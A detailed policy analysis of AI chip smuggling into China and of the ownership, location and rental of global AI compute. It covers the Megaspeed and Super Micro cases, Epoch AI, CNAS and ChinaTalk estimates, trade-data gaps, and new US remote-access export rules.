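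C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership through company filings and describes a web of owners who "may have ties" to China, but the filings do not establish who controls the company. An earlier New York Times investigation covered about $2 billion of purchases and reported allegations that Megaspeed had either re-exported chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Providing access over a network would leave every chip in place, so it could not explain the gap. Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had Chinese ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

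The indictment of 8 December is the first criminal charge connected with Megaspeed. The US Attorney in New York said the defendants had diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not charged its former managing director, Alice Huang.

It is unclear whether the GPUs in the indictment's servers are among the missing 50,000. At eight GPUs each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000, about a sixth of the gap. But if a Japanese company bought the servers, as prosecutors say, Super Micro's sales records would list a Japanese customer, and the import records behind the figure of 136,000 may not include them. In that case, Megaspeed handled more chips than anyone had counted. Epoch AI's April notes treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as different companies and listed Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia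 and Inspur's subsidiary Aivres, not Super Micro.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Nvidia has better information about its chips than any government. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said buyers monitored themselves carefully.

A system is heavy and hard to hide in luggage, but the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly travelled as ordinary freight with ordinary documents. Prosecutors say the $510 million of shipments took place from late April to mid-May 2025, around the time Huang spoke. Nothing in the indictment suggests that he knew of them.

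On 3 December 2026 Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer. He said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and that the supply chain was "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way. The change is significant because Nvidia had been the most prominent voice disputing such smuggling, but his statement is limited evidence because he gave no number and did not say which customers were responsible.

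Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more carefully phrased. He writes that he believes Nvidia has never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. Because this claim is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if several customers were diverting chips. Huang also writes that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. He lists new compliance posts and software called Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to help detect smuggling.

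Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang replied that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns, because the company apparently "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). BIS carried out its own check on Megaspeed, also in June 2025. Nvidia was worried enough by then to give up one of its largest customers in the region, but 18 months later Huang told Senator Elizabeth Warren that "it is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China".

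The two positions are compatible, since a company can stop selling because it is unsure. But Warren accused him of having misled the public and investors, and pressed him on earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He answered, "It was not a lie." Senators also questioned him about a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he had not disclosed. The relationship is relevant to the inquiry because Nvidia was deciding during those years whether Megaspeed was a safe customer. He said he had never given her confidential information.

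Five days later came the indictment that named Megaspeed. Nvidia responded that it was cooperating with the government.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at the start of the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents, records and correspondence on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The inspection records may be the most useful of these. If Nvidia's staff noted the serial numbers of the 86,000 GPUs they catalogued, investigators could compare them with those of the GPUs that Nvidia and the server makers sold to Megaspeed, and would then know which chips to look for.

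## How many chips have reached China outside the rules?

CSET wrote in September 2026 that the exact volume of AI chips smuggled into China "remains unknown". The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI, is about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by buying chips legally or making its own, and that the world had about 22 million. The shares in the table are based on those two totals.

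| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of compute in China | Share of the world's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 290,000 H100e (low end) | 19% | 1% |
| 660,000 H100e (median) | 35% | 3% |
| 1.6 million H100e (high end) | 57% | 7% |

So smuggling may have been a useful supplement to China's compute or the source of most of it. The median estimate is about as much compute as the US developer xAI had at the time. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. They also exclude the chips that TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo, which CNAS treats as a separate source of Chinese compute.

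### Starting from the known cases

Epoch AI made two calculations and averaged the results. One, the diversion calculation, starts from 12 alleged cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, and leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro servers sold to "Company-1" | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 | 111,000 |
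| Aperia and Li Ming (the Singapore fraud case) | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Total, as Epoch AI rounds it | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of the H100e. One of the smaller cases is a student who carried six chips.

Some of these chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. It then allows for doubts specific to each case, such as how much of the Super Micro hardware arrived and whether any of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

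The Megaspeed entry has become harder to judge since April. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, follows the case in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia now says it visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e.

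Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total volume. Epoch AI disagrees, because some allegations may be false, but still considers it almost certain that the total is above 300,000 H100e. The diversion calculation alone would not justify that much confidence, because its published range implies roughly a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Dividing by the detection rate

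The largest adjustment is for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

total smuggled = chips delivered in known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose that 130,000 H100e from the known cases really reached China. That is roughly what Epoch AI's own median result implies.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 80% | About 160,000 H100e |

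Every row uses the same evidence about known cases, yet the highest total is eight times the lowest. Feldgoise compared chip smuggling to an iceberg and said it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent is under water. If 130,000 H100e are visible, the total would be 260,000 with 50 percent undetected and 1.3 million with 90 percent undetected.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, influenced by studies that put the rate at about 25 percent for tax evasion and about 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to do better with chips than with drugs, because when they catch a repeat smuggler they can often trace the earlier shipments too. This seems reasonable, but the rate is still based on an analogy with other crimes rather than measurements of chip smuggling.

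The write-up also gives the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. At 60 percent, the example would give about 217,000 H100e instead of 160,000. The two versions have almost the same median, so the discrepancy matters only for the low end.

Epoch AI produced a range by running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The diversion calculation gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

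A detection rate of 25 percent would mean that nobody has reported 390,000 of the 520,000 H100e in the example, the equivalent of nearly three more schemes as large as the alleged Super Micro one. Large schemes ought to be easier to find than small ones, so 25 percent might be too low. But Grunewald cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed's former managing director helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases together. The report relies on two anonymous sources who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed had bought. If the report is right, a very large scheme was missing from the April list.

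Dividing by a fixed detection rate can also raise the estimate too much when new cases are revealed. If prosecutors reveal another 10,000 H100e, a 25 percent detection rate adds 40,000 to the total. But the new cases could mean that investigators are catching a larger share than assumed, in which case the total should barely change.

### Counting the sellers in China

The resale calculation starts from the buyers' side. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11, including one whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Steve Burke of the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus said in an interview published by Lawfare that he had found people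 in mainland China who would discuss the trade on the record.

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings of separate cards averaged about 400. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they would have to order first, and several can advertise the same server.

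Some of the reported deals were large. A broker who calls himself William arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese electrical-appliance company. According to the report that Epoch AI quotes, the order was so big that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the site. In another deal, the buyer paid $103 million for chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

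To get from these reports to a total, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, following CNAS. With values from the middle of those ranges:

75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers, so the total in the example rises to 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips.

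The low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how the uncertainty in the two numbers compounds. The total also depends heavily on the biggest dealers. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the roughly three months in 2025 when the United States had blocked the H20. For that period, Epoch AI allows for sellers moving chips at a rate of up to about 40,000 a year. A chip that passes through two dealers could be counted twice, which would inflate the total.

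The resale calculation gave a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the average has a narrower range

The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either of the two ranges it combines. Epoch AI repeatedly drew a random result from each simulation and averaged the two, giving more weight to the one for diversion. An average of two results is less likely to be extreme than a single result, just as two dice average six only one time in 36, while one die shows six one time in six.

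Averaging also raises the median, because both simulations produce a few very large totals and an average that includes one of them is high. The combined median of 660,000 is therefore closer to the resale figure, even though the diversion figure has more weight.

How much of the narrowing is justified depends on whether the errors in the two calculations are independent. If they are, weighting the diversion estimate at 60 percent and the resale estimate at 40 percent gives a combined range of about 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as the published one. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, the same weights give about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

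The two estimates are not fully independent, because they use some of the same press reports. Five of the smaller cases appear in both, but they total only about 9,000 H100e. A more important overlap involves the Financial Times report that dealers sold over $1 billion of chips during the H20 ban. Super Micro servers were popular with those dealers, so some may be the same machines as in the indictment. Epoch AI averages the two results instead of adding them, so the overlap does not count any chip twice in the total. But both results would be too high if reporters exaggerated the trade, and too low if large companies were quietly smuggling for themselves. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

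### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study of the subject, found smuggling only "to a limited extent" but said it might grow. By June 2025, CNAS had a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a 90 percent range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. CNAS simulated two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China.

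Aqib Zakaria extended this to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. Most of the figures are as Epoch AI compiled them.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
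| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS's chip count | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 1.7 times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, but three times as much compute (measured in H100e), because about half of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Much of the disagreement between estimates also comes from which chip models they assume were smuggled. Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate is about 23 percent higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk combined when measured in chips, but 47 percent higher in H100e.

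ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), reasoning that smugglers would mostly have chosen H100s and H200s. But about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older, much slower A100s, and Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e. With that figure, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

Tavenner may also have confused chips with H100 equivalents (H100e). Her introduction cites an unnamed estimate that smugglers took "over 450,000" advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips for those years, or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e with the wrong unit. The two figures are too close to tell which one she used.

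Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but the year should almost certainly be 2026, because ChinaTalk covers all of 2025 and mentions the Super Micro charges of March 2026. News of that single indictment raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The median of each of the three estimates falls within the ranges of the other two. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both later estimates build on CNAS's work and all three rely on much the same journalism.

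ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, a quarter of it smuggled, compared with about a third in Epoch AI's estimate. Adding chips that Chinese companies use abroad brings ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China's AI services and training runs need. The match is only a weak check on either number, because the second calculation assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

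All these totals count chips that arrived, whether or not they are in good working order. Nvidia would not repair smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers could repair them.

### Nvidia's denials

For most of this period, Nvidia publicly denied that chips were reaching China outside the rules. Jensen Huang made his denial in May 2025, after reporters had published interviews with dealers in China and a few weeks before CNAS published its estimate. Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him that year, telling Congress that "it's happening" and "it's a fact," according to Quartz.

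Grunewald reports that in November 2026 Huang was still saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. In December he told senators that smuggling did occur. By then, public estimates ran to hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's delivery records and inspections could narrow those estimates considerably, but the company has not published its own figure.

### Trade statistics and the estimates for 2026

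Since September 2026, analysts have also looked for smuggled servers in national trade statistics, which do not depend on indictments or interviews with dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote Epoch AI's April estimate, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. She found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

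Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so an importer in China has little reason to hide the servers, but an exporter in Malaysia may have a good one. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's total for those years. This is compatible with Epoch AI's total because it covers only one route. The $3.2 billion is also more than 200 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS (2026) found by searching for documents that named the chips.

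*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, applies similar reasoning to 2026. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server originally came from. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and a purchase from Taiwan in China's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

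Import and export figures never match exactly, and the category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues think a large part of the trade is in AI hardware because the machines coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. They put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would be:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 GPUs

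If the chips were all H200s, they would amount to 220,000 H100 equivalents, and if they were all B200s, about 500,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole of 2025 is 480,000. But Nanos and colleagues say that many, but not all, of the shipments were direct imports into China. The gap with Taiwan could also include H200s that reached China legally through the United States, which Grunewald estimates at about 40,000.

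SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) also gives a much larger cumulative figure: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the weaker models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which means about 1,000 watts each. That is a fair allowance for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling. Blackwell chips use more power each but do more work per watt, so a mix of the two would contain fewer GPUs but more H100e for the same total power.

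On that conversion, 1.5 gigawatts is at least 1.5 million H100e, near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because SemiAnalysis's includes most of another year, when smuggling may have grown. Outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's figure the way they can check Epoch AI's list of cases, because it comes from a model that is sold to subscribers and draws partly on private sources.

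## Where is the world's AI compute, and who controls it?

Estimates of smuggling cover only chips that enter China. A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in Malaysia and belong to a firm in Singapore. Whether those chips count as Chinese, Malaysian or Singaporean compute depends on whether an analyst classifies them by location, owner, operator or user.

The operator runs the machines and decides who can log in. The operator and the owner are often the same company, but in guidance for the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, BIS recognised that different companies may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips, handle network security and use the compute. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply for approval.

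### One cluster, five jurisdictions

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud on a cluster in Malaysia. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the plan is for about 500 Nvidia systems with 36,000 B200 chips in total, and would likely cost more than $2.5 billion. By BIS's measure of speed, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the cluster would supply roughly 82,000 H100 equivalents. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

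Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and that Aivres, the US subsidiary of China's Inspur, would supply it. Aolani is based in Singapore, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Its founding investors include K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm.

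| Party | Who has direct legal power over it | What that government can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site | Malaysia | How many servers are there, if officials visit |
| Aolani, owner and operator | Singapore, and Malaysia for its business there | Its accounts, and its contracts if police investigate |
| Holding company and investors | The Cayman Islands, Singapore and any other investor's home country | Who holds the shares, but little about the chips |
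| Aivres and Nvidia, suppliers | United States | Orders, delivery addresses and the buyer's promises |
| ByteDance, user | China, and the countries where it has offices | What it rents and what it runs there |

The United States has no obvious authority over Aolani as a company, but it can apply its export rules to the chips and stop the suppliers from delivering more. Malaysia can send inspectors into the building, but it does not require data centres to name their end users. China is probably best placed to learn what the cluster is for, because it can ask ByteDance directly.

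The term "user" is also imprecise. ByteDance said it wanted the compute for research outside China and for its customers around the world. It has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so an engineer in California might be running a job in Malaysia for a company that BIS classifies by its Beijing headquarters.

Even the number of chips is unclear from public sources. In September 2026 Aolani announced that it would install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines, bringing its total to more than 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA* (2026). Without those 22,000, the total is about 26,000, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. The ByteDance plan may have shrunk, or some of the 22,000 may be part of it.

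It was also unclear in March who was paying for the new cluster, which would cost about 25 times as much as the roughly $100 million worth of hardware Aolani then had. The September deal with Nvidia includes revenue sharing and credit support. Because Nvidia takes a share of the revenue, it presumably sees some of Aolani's accounts, and may know more about Aolani's customers than the Malaysian government does.

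### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few very large American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owns the most, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed itself. These chips are easier to track than Nvidia's because most never pass through a distributor.

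No company publishes a list of its chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, adjusts the result against what each customer says it spent on equipment, and then assigns Nvidia's chips in the same proportions. Suppose Nvidia sells 2 million H100e in a quarter and analysts attribute 15 percent of its revenue to Microsoft:

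2 million × 0.15 = 300,000 H100e for Microsoft

This calculation works well if the big customers buy a similar mix of chips at similar prices. It will undercount the chips of any customer that gets a large discount.

The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but coverage is weaker before 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists as owners the largest US cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers, who are grouped together. Large owners such as Microsoft and Google are fairly unlikely to lose track of 50,000 GPUs. Most of the doubtful cases involve firms of about Aolani's size, which have no entries of their own.

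The world total is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, needing over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's smuggling report in April implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. The stock grows so fast that a few extra months of sales could explain much of the difference, but revisions may also have contributed.

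The owners of AI chips are not always their users, since most developers of leading models rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes this point about its own data, and its *AI Chip Users* therefore estimates use separately. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in 2025 but may use a much larger share within a few years. If their share does grow, a government could learn more about how the world uses AI chips by asking a handful of companies, at least outside China.

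### Which countries the chips are in

Ownership data are a poor guide to where chips are, because an American company may put its chips in Johor or Dublin. The usual baseline for location is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They collected public reports of 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019 and found that about 75 percent of the systems' computing performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies held about 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019, and governments and universities held most of the rest.

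But the 500 systems covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The dataset probably understates China's share, because Chinese operators have had reason since 2022 to say little about their hardware. Coverage has not improved much since then. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, also from Epoch AI, only 15 percent of frontier chips are in identified facilities. The world now has several times as many chips, so analysts have had to find many new sites to keep the percentage steady.

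In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford recorded which kinds of GPU customers could rent in each region where large cloud companies offer their services. They found some countries with chips suited to training, others with chips better suited to running finished models, and many with neither. In later work on "compute sovereignty", they examined whether each country hosts AI compute, which country's companies run it, and which country's companies supplied the chips. The New York Times reported in 2025, using the Oxford data, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of those available to outside customers.

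The Oxford method is easy to repeat because cloud companies advertise what they rent out. An analyst can use it to learn that a type of chip is available in Singapore, but not whether there are 100 or 100,000 of them. It also misses clusters that companies keep for their own use.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether you count the chips located in China or the chips Chinese companies use. Based on figures in Epoch AI's smuggling report, about 1.9 million of the world's 22 million H100 equivalents, or 9 percent, were in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's totals imply that Chinese companies used about another million abroad, which would raise the share to 13 percent. The 4-point difference is approximate because the two sources count differently.

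Another common measure groups compute by the developer's nationality. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A model that ByteDance trained in Malaysia would count as Chinese on that chart, which a reader could easily mistake for a map of where the chips are.

### What satellites, power and company accounts reveal

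Satellite images show that a building exists, how far construction has progressed and how much cooling equipment it has. Analysts use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the servers can draw, and they check the estimate against building permits and grid connections. None of this evidence identifies who owns the servers or who uses them.

Estimating the number of chips at a site from its power capacity requires knowing the chip model. An H100 needs about 1,000 watts in all, whereas Aolani announced 48,000 GPUs in just over 100 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts each. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold 100,000 H100s or fewer than half as many of the newest chips. The error in total compute is much smaller, since 48,000 chips as fast as a B200 equal about 109,000 H100e. Power capacity therefore indicates a site's total computing speed fairly well even when the chip model is unknown,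 provided that AI chips fill the building.

Announced capacity is weaker evidence. In October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts of additional data center capacity in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). The full 500 megawatts would power about 240,000 GPUs at 2,100 watts each. A letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy those GPUs, and a month later new US rules made it much harder to rent them to Chinese customers.

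Company accounts are good evidence of how much money changed hands, but they are much less useful for finding chips, partly because Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation for Nvidia's reported China revenue of $12.4 billion in the six months to July, about 7 percent of its total. The short seller Culper Research put the Chinese share of the previous fiscal year at more than 20 percent by including chips that other companies bought to serve Chinese customers. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. But the two figures also measure different things. Nvidia would count a purchase by Aolani for ByteDance under Singapore, while Culper would count it under China.

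### How much Chinese companies rent

Chinese firms began renting restricted chips soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a speech-recognition company already on the US Entity List, got access to Nvidia A100s through cloud services and other third parties.

Recent cases are far larger. Besides the Aolani cluster, ByteDance was reportedly considering a cluster of over 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Parekh, citing the Journal's investigation, writes that ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, a data-centre company, and that Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia, with backing from the US investment firm BlackRock. Nearly all of this comes from one newspaper's sources and documents, but Nvidia has not disputed the Aolani arrangement and has called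 such clusters legal.

ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100e is the best public estimate of the total. The industry's estimate that half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market allows a rough check. At 1,000 watts per H100e:

700 megawatts ÷ 1,000 watts = 700,000 H100e

That is close to an upper limit for Malaysia, because many of those servers hold no AI chips. It still shows that a million across all countries is physically plausible. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies were getting more compute from renting than from smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e.

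### Why renting was legal, and what changed

In 2009 BIS advised a company that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the reasoning is that nothing has left the country if customers cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The position predates large language models and suited US cloud companies well for a long time.

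In April 2026, Epoch AI correctly described renting as generally permitted, but much of it has required a licence since 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

According to the law firms, BIS still regulates movements of hardware under the new rule, and the sender needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to customers from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

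The Aolani cluster would exceed the threshold more than a hundred times over:

36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 1.3 billion TPP

Five of its 500 racks would be enough. An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese tenant's chips among several sites, so BIS counts the chips in "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, but it would struggle to train one large model that way because training needs fast connections between chips. Running a finished model for customers is easier to spread out, so the limit will probably restrain training more than inference.

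*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS made an exception for recommendation systems in online shops and social media. ByteDance, whose main product is a social network that runs on recommendations, could argue that some of its Malaysian chips only choose videos for TikTok users. An inspector looking at the racks could not tell whether this was true. The exception depends entirely on how the chips are used, which is the fourth fact and the hardest of the four to check.

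BIS has a weaker legal basis for regulating existing clusters. If a data centre in Johor received its chips in 2025 and has served ByteDance ever since, there has been no new shipment or change of use. The operator must still obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, but the threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS's main sanction is to block further chip deliveries. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of such earlier deployments contestable.

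Export controls also have a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre on US soil and use it from abroad. The chips in that data centre have not been exported, so a rule that applies only to exports does not cover them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, even without a shipment or transfer. The Act would not itself ban renting, because BIS would have to write the detailed rules.

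The Senate version has two Republican sponsors, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The November rule makes the Act less urgent for data centres in Southeast Asia. The Act may still matter there if an operator challenges BIS's authority over chips received before the rule, because a clear statute would be much harder to contest than BIS's reading of its own regulations.

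### Who checks the customer

All of these restrictions rely on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. That December, The Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that the department might still update the proposal before the end of the year. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

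The chip rules have since begun to require customer checks. The H200 policy of January 2026 makes them a condition of licences for China, and the November rule extends similar requirements to data centres elsewhere. Under that rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The lawyer Scott Wise expects that cloud companies will also need documents for individual transactions if the Remote Access Security Act passes (Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

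A cloud company can easily confirm that a tenant called ByteDance is Chinese, but it is harder to trace who owns a new Singapore company whose shareholder is another new company in the British Virgin Islands. Investigators at C4ADS could not establish whether Megaspeed's owners had ties to China, and a sales team trying to close a deal will probably not do better. If an honest tenant sublets some of its chips, the operator may still not know who is using them, because it sees only the tenant's account.

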